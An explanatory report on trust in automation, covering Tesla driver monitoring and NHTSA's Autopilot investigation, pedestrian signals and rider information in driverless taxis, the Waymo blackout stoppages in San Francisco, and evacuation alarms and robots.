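| Asleep, arm resting on the wheel | May pass | May pass | Warns if it has a view of the eyes |
| Asleep in dark glasses, hands off the wheel | Warns | Warns | May be unable to tell |
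| Facing the road, thinking about something else | May pass | Passes | Passes |

A car with both a camera and a touch sensor can cover most of these cases, but not the last. In Victor's 2018 test-track study, some drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a camera that checked only gaze direction would have classed them all as attentive. Researchers have looked for subtler signs of a wandering mind, such as eyes that stop moving around the scene. These signs are hard to interpret, because a driver on an empty motorway may have good reason to look straight ahead.

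The software also needs a rule for how long a driver may look away. Suppose a car warns him after five seconds and restarts its timer whenever he looks up. If he repeatedly looks at his phone for four seconds and at the road for one, his eyes are off the road 80% of the time and the car never warns him. A car can prevent this by adding up the time he spends looking away. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has tested for both single long glances and repeated short ones since 2023.

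### From a reminder to a lockout

Most systems begin with a mild reminder and become more insistent. UN Regulation 79, an older international rule on steering equipment, sets maximum times for systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel:

- After 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, the car must show a visual warning.
- After 30 seconds, the warning must turn red and a sound must start.
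- At most 30 seconds after that, the steering assistance must switch off, with a different and more urgent sound for at least five seconds or until the driver takes the wheel.

At 108 km/h, a car travels 450 meters before the visual warning and up to 1.8 kilometers before the assistance switches off. These delays may be adequate for a driver who has relaxed his grip while watching the road, but they are far too long for one who is asleep. Switching off the assistance is also a poor last step when the driver is asleep, because it leaves nobody steering.

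Many newer systems therefore keep steering while they slow the car to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. Some brake in short pulses first, to rouse the driver. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, though less so than continuing with nobody in control. Afterwards the driver may be unable to switch the system on again, usually until the next trip. This lockout is meant to discourage repeated inattention.

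Warning drivers sooner catches more lapses but also produces more false reminders, which annoy people. Manufacturers have had wide freedom to choose the balance. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in August 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence it had used to decide how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that people using FSD could send text messages in some traffic conditions. Digital Trends notes that texting while driving is illegal in almost all US states.

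### What drivers learn from reminders

Reminders change how drivers behave. In the IIHS study of new Tesla drivers, warnings escalated past the initial stage less often after the first week.

But drivers usually responded by nudging the wheel, which was enough to register on the torque sensor and can be done without looking up. A driver who gets a reminder every few minutes and clears each one with a nudge practices nudging far more often than dealing with a failure. IIHS's president concluded that escalating reminders change behavior, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into more attentive driving.

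There is less evidence on lockouts. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, often cleared his lockouts by briefly shifting into Park. His record shows that a determined driver can easily get around a weak lockout, though one driver's record isn't enough to tell how lockouts affect most drivers.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The fullest evidence on driver monitoring in everyday use comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The agency opened it in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before.

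That number is easy to misread. NHTSA set aside 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. Another 75 involved a test version of FSD. The agency concentrated on three types that together made up 467 crashes:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
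- In 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. A car at 108 km/h travels 150 meters in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 110 meters to stop from that speed, so five seconds is enough to avoid a stationary obstacle.

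In 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. According to NHTSA, an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

The most important finding for driver monitoring is that people crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. NHTSA had already said in June 2022 that most drivers in the crashes under review seemed to have complied with the car's alerts. Since they had complied, the car required the wrong thing of them, or too little of it. Louder or more frequent warnings might have helped if the drivers had been ignoring them.

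Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that steers, made the problem worse because it resisted when the driver turned the wheel and switched off if he turned it hard enough. He had to apply enough force for the monitor to detect, but not so much that he switched Autosteer off. In 43 of the 55 accidental cancellations that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with automation that drivers could use very freely.

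These crashes show that the monitor failed to stop many drivers from using Autopilot without supervising it, which is enough to call the monitor inadequate. They do not show how often Autopilot drivers stop watching. Attentive drivers who brake in time don't crash, so a sample of crashes will contain many inattentive drivers however well the monitor works. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla learned mainly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

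### What the recall changed

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall report, which NHTSA published, states that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also states that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis and issued the recall to resolve the investigation.

The remedy was an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla in May, lists the update's five parts and the agency's doubts about some of them.

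| Problem | Change | NHTSA's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering by accident and don't realize it | An option that cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can switch it off, even while moving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
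| Drivers stop attending during the trip | One-week suspension after repeated lockouts | |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y | |

The suspension is the biggest change for someone like McGee. A driver gets a strike for letting a warning escalate or for frequent inattention, and three strikes make a "strikeout", which switches Autopilot off. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera, the driver loses Autopilot for a week. With 23 strikeouts, McGee should have lost Autopilot under that rule at least once before his crash, and shifting into Park is not supposed to restore it.

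However, a suspension depends on the monitor noticing inattention. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA's test center found that the warnings began at the same point with the old and new software. A driver whose arm satisfied the torque sensor before the recall could therefore probably still satisfy it afterwards if the camera had no view of him. The update also left Autopilot available off the highway, although the recall report describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways.

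### Crashes after the remedy

On April 25, 2024, the day it published its crash findings, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver seemed to have turned off the automatic steering by accident.

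These 20 crashes prove that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may still have reduced it. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, compared with between four and five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. The two counts are not comparable, however, because the later one was preliminary and included only cars with the update, which reached the fleet gradually. A fair comparison would need the miles people drove on Autopilot with and without the update.

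NHTSA asked Tesla for that information week by week, along with counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. It also asked whether Tesla had estimated how many crashes each change would prevent. These records could show whether week-long suspensions make drivers more careful. But Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) includes no public version. Another NHTSA memo (2024) extended the deadline for one answer to August 28 of that year.

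NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the update by January 2026. For an over-the-air recall, this figure counts the cars that received the update and doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. The query has produced no published outcome, and Digital Trends listed none in a timeline from October 2026, two and a half years after the query began.

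### Sleeping drivers

The recall concerned Autopilot, and the query excludes FSD, Tesla's more capable partial automation system. In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US Department of Transportation and NHTSA to act on the misuse of both systems. His letter cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026.

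The videos can't establish how common this is, and some may be staged. But they suggest that a monitor can miss a driver who has his eyes closed or isn't facing the road. Some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking it, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi. In a letter requesting an answer by September 30, Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitor under those conditions, and what findings would lead the agency to treat it as a safety defect. The letter has no legal force of its own. Tesla and the two agencies did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

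The letter also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly introduced in a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". FSD requires constant supervision, and the message recommends it to a driver just after the car has detected that he is less able to provide that. NHTSA has raised the same concern with Tesla, warning that the feature could encourage overreliance. Tesla may think a drowsy person is safer with the car steering, which could be true for the next few minutes if he would otherwise drift off the road. But a message telling him to stop and rest would address the drowsiness itself.

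A month after the letter, on October 13, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The closure had cones, flares and flashing lights. The 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. So far, his statement is the main evidence that FSD was in use, and Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* described the investigation as ongoing. If the car's data confirm his account, investigators will want to know whether the monitor warned him and for how long.

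### What rules and ratings require

No US federal rule specifies how a partially automated car must monitor its driver. NHTSA investigates cars already on the road and can seek a recall. Elsewhere, regulators have begun to set requirements that a car must meet before it goes on sale, and rating organizations try to influence manufacturers through buyers.

| Requirement | What it tests | Date | Legal force |
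|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Monitoring, warnings and system limits, through documents, track tests and road tests | In force since September 22, 2024 | Binding for approval in countries that apply it |
| Euro NCAP assisted driving grade | Balance between the help a car gives and the engagement it demands | Since 2020 | None; advice to buyers |
| IIHS safeguard rating | Monitoring of eyes and hands, speed of alerts, emergency stop, lockout | First results March 2024 | None; advice to buyers |
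| China's standard for combined driver assistance | Monitoring of hands and gaze, warnings, lockout, driving tests | Draft of September 2025, with a planned start in 2027 | Mandatory once in force |

Unlike the older steering rule, UN Regulation 171 requires cars with driver control assistance systems, a form of partial automation, to check where the driver is looking as well as whether they are holding the wheel. A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) prepared the text, and the binding version is UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions concerning the approval* (2024). The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) gives the regulation's date of entry into force.

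Regulators have since been loosening the requirement to hold the wheel. A first set of amendments allows some systems to skip reminders to do so (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). In January 2026 the working party adopted a further draft that would let cars begin maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off on motorways and hands on elsewhere (European Transport Safety Council, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). The council, a campaign group, called the technology risky. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but worried that the changes would bring these systems too close to automated driving. An April proposal would let cars withhold hands-on reminders on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

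The amendments effectively replace a check on the driver's hands with a better check on the eyes. This is reasonable for detecting distraction, since a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. But the 2023 simulator study of failures in a bend found that drivers can steer sooner if their hands are already on the wheel. Hands-off driving also makes monitoring depend entirely on the camera, which may not work if the driver is wearing sunglasses.

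Euro NCAP scores how much a car assists the driver and how well it keeps the driver engaged. Only the lower of these two scores counts toward the car's grade, along with a separate score for emergency backup. In 2020 the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement. Only the 36 counted of the two, and the car received a grade of "moderate" despite having some of the best technology in the test. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for weak driver monitoring by making the car steer better, which would probably reduce the driver's attention further.

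IIHS rates a system's safeguards as good only if the system monitors the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, slows the car if the driver doesn't respond, and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Of the first 14 systems that IIHS rated, 11 were poor, two were marginal and one, from Lexus, was acceptable. So other carmakers had poor safeguards too, although NHTSA considered Tesla's combination of freedom and weak monitoring unusual.

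China's draft standard for partial automation, which it calls combined driver assistance, would make similar requirements a condition of sale. The draft is separate from GB 44721-2026, the mandatory standard for conditional automation and driverless vehicles. China published that standard on July 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

### How much can a better monitor achieve?

Supporters of monitoring can argue that it keeps drivers attentive even when the car is reliable. If good performance tempts people to look away, a camera that detects this within seconds can stop the habit from forming, and a strict lockout can exclude the few who persist. The crashes that NHTSA reviewed support this argument. In more than half of the frontal crashes with timing data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so looking up would have given many drivers a good chance of avoiding the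 crash.

The opposing argument is that people are poor at watching for rare events, and a monitor makes them face the road without giving them anything more to do. Some of the time drivers spend looking at the road because of a monitor may therefore be less useful than time they spend looking because they want to know what is happening.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate both arguments. Suppose drivers without a monitor look away 30% of the time, and miss 80% of the failures that happen while they are looking away and 10% of those that happen while they are watching the road. Overall they miss 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of failures. A perfect gaze monitor, which kept their eyes on the road all the time, would reduce this to 10% and prevent about two-thirds of the misses.

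Now suppose that people miss 28% of failures while looking, the proportion who crashed on Victor's track. They would miss about 44% without a monitor and 28% with a perfect one, so the monitor would prevent only a little over a third of the misses. The true miss rate while looking is unknown and surely varies with the road and the type of failure. On either assumption, monitoring is well worth having, but drivers still couldn't be relied on to catch nearly every failure.

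Whether that is acceptable also depends on the benefits of partial automation. Some missed failures might be acceptable if it prevented many crashes that people cause when they drive themselves. But the NTSB said in April 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to a headline in Claims Journal. If so, a monitor mostly limits a risk that drivers accept for comfort, and other people on the road share that risk without the benefit.

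Designers can also give the driver more to do. NHTSA found systems at other manufacturers that let the driver steer a little without switching off, which keeps him physically involved in driving. IIHS gives credit to cars that require the driver to start or confirm a lane change. Such cars are less relaxing to use, but their drivers regularly practice the actions they will need when the automation fails.

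## Does the problem disappear when the car needs no driver?

Nobody in a driverless car has to watch the road, a task that drivers of partially automated cars do badly. A rider who reads or sleeps is using the car as intended. But people still have to decide how far to trust it. Adults decide whether to ride in it, and parents decide whether to let a child ride alone. Pedestrians decide whether to step into the road in front of it, and officials decide whether to let a company run a fleet in a city.

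Riders, pedestrians and officials can't easily correct a mistake. A rider usually can't take over once the trip has begun, and a pedestrian has only a few seconds to react. Officials can withdraw a permit, but they often learn about failures late and from the company itself.

### What riders want to know

*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a 2026 essay by the neurosurgeon Slotkin, describes a ride in a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco. The car stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there when the light turned green. The screen showed that the car was tracking the dumpster, but Slotkin couldn't tell why the car wasn't moving. It eventually pulled around the dumpster just before a remote worker's voice came on, so Slotkin never learned whether the car or the worker had solved the problem. Slotkin had called resistance to driverless cars an ethical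 failure a month earlier, yet still found it hard not to feel that this one was broken.

A blind rider can't check where a driverless car is by looking out of the window. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) reviews what blind and partially sighted people want from such a car. In focus groups by Brinkley and colleagues, 53% wanted a way to verify where they were, and some worried that the car could take them to the wrong place without their noticing. Blind passengers interviewed about Uber and Lyft said they liked drivers to mention landmarks on the way and obstacles at the destination. If the driver didn't mention these, they asked, which they couldn't do in a driverless taxi.

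Colley and colleagues then tested how much information a car should give its riders. They showed 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, three six-minute videos of the same simulated ride. The first version had only basic safety sounds. The second added spoken information about the car's maneuvers and the journey's progress, and the third also described the sights and the surroundings at the destination. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.10 for the first version and 3.97 for the second, but no higher for the third (3.94).

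It is less clear that people understood the ride better. They rated their understanding higher with the fullest version than with the basic one, but Colley and colleagues warn that this questionnaire is sensitive to the amount of information people receive. The researchers didn't test whether participants knew what the car had detected. The car also handled every event correctly, so the experiment couldn't show whether the information would help a rider recognize a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that information makes riders comfortable than that it improves their judgment.

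One sighted participant said the pedestrian sounds could make them more anxious, because a missing sound might mean the car hadn't detected someone. This participant was using the sounds to check what the car had detected, and a rider who does that will sometimes have good reason to be less comfortable.

Colley and colleagues don't think it is viable to show the car's uncertainty to disabled passengers who can't take over. That seems right during the ride, since a low confidence number would mostly frighten people. Before the ride, though, a passenger can act on it, for instance by not setting off in heavy rain. Information at the end of the trip can matter too, because a blind rider has to choose which side to get out on. One blind participant singled out the description of the destination as useful, while another participant with a visual impairment wanted to turn off the sightseeing information.

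### Signals to pedestrians

A pedestrian can sometimes tell from a driver's nod or wave that it is safe to cross. Designers have proposed replacing those gestures with external displays, which researchers call external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs). Some show what the car is doing, with a word such as "Braking" or a light band that means the car is stopping. Others give the pedestrian an instruction, with the word "Walk" or a green figure.

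In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 75% of respondents trusted a driverless car more when it had an external display, and about 20% trusted it less. Their answers don't show what people would do if the display were wrong.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, tried this on a small scale. Eighteen people each met an approaching car 12 times in virtual reality. A green figure on the car's display meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it wouldn't. For nine participants, the display was wrong on the ninth trial. About half of the nine saw a green figure on a car that kept going, and the rest saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped.

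All nine waited. Those who saw the yellow hand stayed put even though the car had stopped in front of them, so they believed the display over the car's behavior. Trust in the display and confidence in the car fell sharply but recovered by the next trial, much as drivers' trust did in the simulator experiments by Kraus and colleagues. Nobody told the experimenter that anything had gone wrong.

Holländer and colleagues saw this quick recovery as a basis for overtrust, but nobody in their experiment stepped in front of a moving car because of the display. Only four or five people faced the error that could have led them to do so. Even if a third of all pedestrians would step out in that situation, about one in eight groups of five would include nobody who did.

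In a larger experiment, people did step out. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people cross a virtual single-lane road in a room-sized simulator. A car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h, and participants knew that a pulsing white light band meant it was yielding. After 18 correct signals, the band lit up when the car was 38 meters from the crossing point, less than three seconds away at that speed, but the car kept going.

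The researchers left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Of the other 53 people, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, and the car hit some of them. In the earlier trials, when cars had driven past with the light off, the same 53 people had been on the road only about four times in more than 600 encounters. The false signal therefore seems to have caused nearly all of this overreliance.

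Participants rated their trust at around 2 out of 10 after the false signal. A second false signal came 13 trials later, and this time only five of the 53 participants were on the road. All five belonged to a group whose light normally came on a second after the car began to brake. Nobody stepped out in the group whose light normally came on a second before braking, although Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected that group to do worse. They suggest that the early signal had given people enough time to learn to check that the car was slowing. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

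A real display would presumably be wrong far less often than once in 19 signals, but a fleet would send many signals. If its cars signal to pedestrians 100,000 times a day and one signal in 10,000 is false, there would be ten false signals a day. If 36% of pedestrians stepped out in response, as in the simulator, three or four a day would walk in front of a moving car. Emergency braking would prevent some of the collisions. But people might rely on the display even more after a longer run of correct signals than they did after the simulator's 18.

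### Stopping, but for someone else

A signal can also mislead without any malfunction. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, studied a car that slows down either to let a pedestrian cross or to join a queue at a traffic light further ahead. In virtual reality, 29 people each met 72 cars that yielded to them and 18 that slowed for the queue. Each car showed either no signal, a slowly pulsing light band or flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let somebody go. Nobody told participants what the signals meant.

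Participants had 14 virtual collisions, all with cars slowing for the queue, and 11 involved flashing headlights. About 6% of the encounters in which such a car flashed its headlights ended in a collision, compared with under 1% of the others. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions. The unfamiliar light band had little effect, probably because people had no reason to think it was an invitation. Participants became more cautious with experience, and 13 of the collisions happened in the first two of three blocks of trials.

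Roads with several lanes add another difficulty, because a car can signal only its own intentions. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with two lanes of driverless cars. The signals misled people mainly when a car in the far lane was yielding and cars in the near lane were not. In that situation, instructions such as "Walk" led to more misjudgments than descriptions such as "Braking", though people spent longer looking at the descriptions. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked and waited for an unusually short time, which is a weaker measure than whether they were in a car's path.

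These results favor displays that describe what the car is doing and are closely tied to its braking. A pedestrian can check "Braking" against the car's movement, but "Walk" also implies that the other lanes are safe, which the car does not control. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for someone else. That may help some adults, but designers can't assume that every child or visitor has been taught this. Early, visible braking helps people who have had no training, and it still helps if the display fails.

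### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride across the city. In normal conditions, the same cars had one of the best safety records on the road.

Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the event, explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and some cars waited in the street.

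This precaution works well when cars need help at different times, because a small team can then serve a large fleet. Suppose workers can answer 300 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut produces 800 requests in an hour, 500 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last car will stand still for another hour and 40 minutes. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this delay. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped taxis also blocked other taxis. Workers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

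In January 2026, Waymo would not say in public remarks to the state regulator how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco later reported 1,593 stoppages, based on data that Waymo had submitted to the regulator. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Dividing this count by the 7,000 signals wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car could also stop away from a signal, for instance behind another stopped car.

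Slotkin's essay treats the event largely as a problem of appearances, because no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt. Trent Victor, lead author of the 2018 test-track study and now Waymo's director of safety science, calls it "an interpretation problem" in the essay. But San Francisco told the state regulator of three incidents in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Stopping may be safest for the people in the car, but it can endanger someone waiting for a fire engine stuck behind that car.

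Waymo paused its service during the outage and told its cars to pull over. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The company then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The software change should reduce the backlog, but cars will probably also cross more dark intersections without a person confirming that it is safe. To judge that trade-off, officials would need to know how often the remote workers had overruled the car.

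Waymo apologized at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company and the city agreed that everyone relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars. The city cannot regulate the service. KQED reports that on July 4, more than 30 Waymos then got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. An update about power cuts would not obviously help with a holiday crowd. Lurie has since called on regulators to consider whether driverless cars are reliable in extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

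### What a 94% lower crash rate covers

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe on ordinary days is very good. According to company figures cited by Slotkin, over more than 220 million driverless miles the cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. They also had 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

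Slotkin counts three crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars that led to a death or a serious injury, none of them the Waymo's fault. Two people died and one was seriously hurt. If those three crashes are the ones behind the 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, but even 82% would be a large improvement. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, since at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only two or three in that distance.

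This record justifies trusting a Waymo on an ordinary trip in the areas where it has driven those miles. It is weaker evidence about conditions that were rare in those miles. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio. In June the company recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving, after several cars had entered stretches of highway closed for construction. A rider with well-calibrated trust could take the car to work every day and still refuse it during a flood warning.

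A crash rate also leaves out stoppages. Waymo had 1,593 stoppages during the power cut but no crashes, so its crash rate would have looked as good as before. A city deciding whether to allow a fleet needs to know how often and for how long the cars block a street, and how many the operator can rescue at once. According to SFCTA, a bill before Congress, H.R. 4376, would make companies publish their driverless mileage and report incidents such as unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles. A House subcommittee considered it in January 2026.

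People can't assume that Waymo's results hold for other companies either. Tesla runs driverless taxis in parts of Texas, and Amazon's Zoox operates in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. The federal order that makes operators report crashes doesn't require them to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does.

Even complete figures are reliable only if the operator reports honestly. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over to the curb, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. As in the power cut, a normally sensible precaution did harm in an unusual case. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California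 suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors has since closed Cruise.

### When distrust costs lives

Slotkin argues that people expect machines to be perfect while accepting about 115 road deaths a day in the United States, or roughly 42,000 a year. If driverless cars took over a tenth of US driving and had 80% fewer deaths, they would prevent nearly 3,400 deaths a year, though no one could identify the people saved. On those assumptions, if distrust delayed the change by a year, nearly 3,400 more people would die.

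The argument depends on uncertain assumptions. The 80% is a guess about deaths, for which there is still little data, and it covers many roads where Waymo has little experience. Riders who switch from trains do not make the roads safer. Distrust also has to be the reason the cars are not used more. Where a company already has more willing riders than its cars can serve, persuading more people to ride achieves nothing. The argument is stronger for a city or state that bans the service outright.

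A safety measure that works can still be abolished if people dislike it. In 1974, US regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting unless the people in front had buckled up. It did what regulators wanted, but drivers hated it, partly because a heavy bag of groceries on a seat could set it off, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Slotkin also points to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. That reaction can be miscalibrated, but a machine's mistake sometimes deserves more weight, because every car in a fleet may run the same software and repeat it.

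People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more confident in driverless cars than people who haven't ridden in one. Some of them probably learned from the ride that their fears were exaggerated. Others rode because they already trusted the car, so a survey comparing riders with non-riders can't show how much a first ride changes people's minds.

### Will riders trust the wrong car?

A rider who has learned to relax in a driverless taxi may later buy a car with partial automation, which looks much the same from the driver's seat but requires constant supervision. Tesla makes the two easier to confuse by running driverless taxis and selling supervised cars under one brand. Fifty uneventful taxi rides give the rider almost no information about whether another system will brake for a stationary lorry, but they may feel like evidence about self-driving cars in general.

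There is no direct evidence on this, but the closest comes from Holländer's experiment, where one wrong symbol lowered people's confidence in the whole car as well as in the display. Lee and See would describe such trust as having low functional specificity. If distrust spreads so easily from one part of a car to the rest, trust might spread from one car to another, though that is a guess based on nine people. Researchers could test it by giving one group a few weeks of driverless rides and another group ordinary taxi rides, then counting the failures each group misses in a simulator with a partially automated car.

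## How can evacuation robots, signs and alerts earn the right response?

People may distrust driverless cars more than they should, and fire alarms have had the same problem for decades. Wagner notes that many people who hear an alarm assume it is false and do nothing. An evacuation robot can't save people who won't follow it, however well it finds its way. But designers can't aim only for obedience, because official guidance is sometimes wrong.

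### The World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001

The best-known example of people ignoring an evacuation order followed the terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) reports that firefighters on a final sweep through the towers found office workers still at their desks six hours after the order to leave.

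These workers were probably not defying an order. The 9/11 Commission staff statement *Emergency Preparedness and Response* says that the bomb knocked out the public address system and the emergency lighting, and that smoke made the dark stairwells impassable. *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy and Proulx, 1997) reports that over 1,000 people were injured on their way out. Someone on a smoke-free floor who had heard nothing, or who had found smoke in the stairwell, may have been right to stay.

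On September 11, 2001, people in the South Tower received a clear but wrong instruction. After a plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m., an announcement in the South Tower said, as one survivor recalled it, "Building 2 is secure. There is no need to evacuate Building 2." It added that people on their way out could return to their offices, and some did. At 9:03, a second plane hit the South Tower.

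Many people had left anyway. *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* (2005), by the US standards institute NIST, estimates that about 75% of those above the 78th floor had got below it by then. Some of them had started leaving before the announcement or never heard it, so not all of them were disobeying it. Of the people still on or above the floors the plane hit, 619 died.

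Gershon and colleagues surveyed 1,444 people who got out of the two towers. In the South Tower, people who heard an announcement were more likely to start leaving late (odds ratio 1.51). For example, if 40% of those who heard no announcement left late, about 50% of those who heard one would have. The true effect was probably larger, because the survey could not include anyone who obeyed the announcement and died.

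The advice may have seemed sensible when staff gave it at ten to nine, but reasonable guidance can become deadly within a quarter of an hour. The Port Authority, which built the towers, told the commission that falling debris outside may have prompted the advice, and a fire chief said that a second plane was beyond anyone's imagination.

The survey also suggests that distrust of alarms explains only part of why people took an average of six minutes to set off, so a more credible alarm would not have eliminated the delay. About a quarter of respondents (26%) said that false alarms had sounded at least monthly before the attack, but only 5% said they had hesitated because they didn't want to waste time on another one. Far more had stopped to gather belongings (40%) or look for friends and colleagues (33%).

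### Five principles for an evacuation robot

Wagner's 2021 review proposes five principles for designing evacuation robots:

1. **Do no harm.** The robot must not send people toward danger, block a passage or slow people down by attracting onlookers. Having no robot is better than having one that may increase the risk.
2. **Communicate understandably with as diverse a population as possible.** Directions only in English, for instance, could lower the survival rate of people who don't speak it. Gestures, lights, signs and sound together reach more people.
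3. **Be authoritative.** Police-style beacons, forceful gestures and commands can make people comply. Designers should avoid a childish or overly commercial look.
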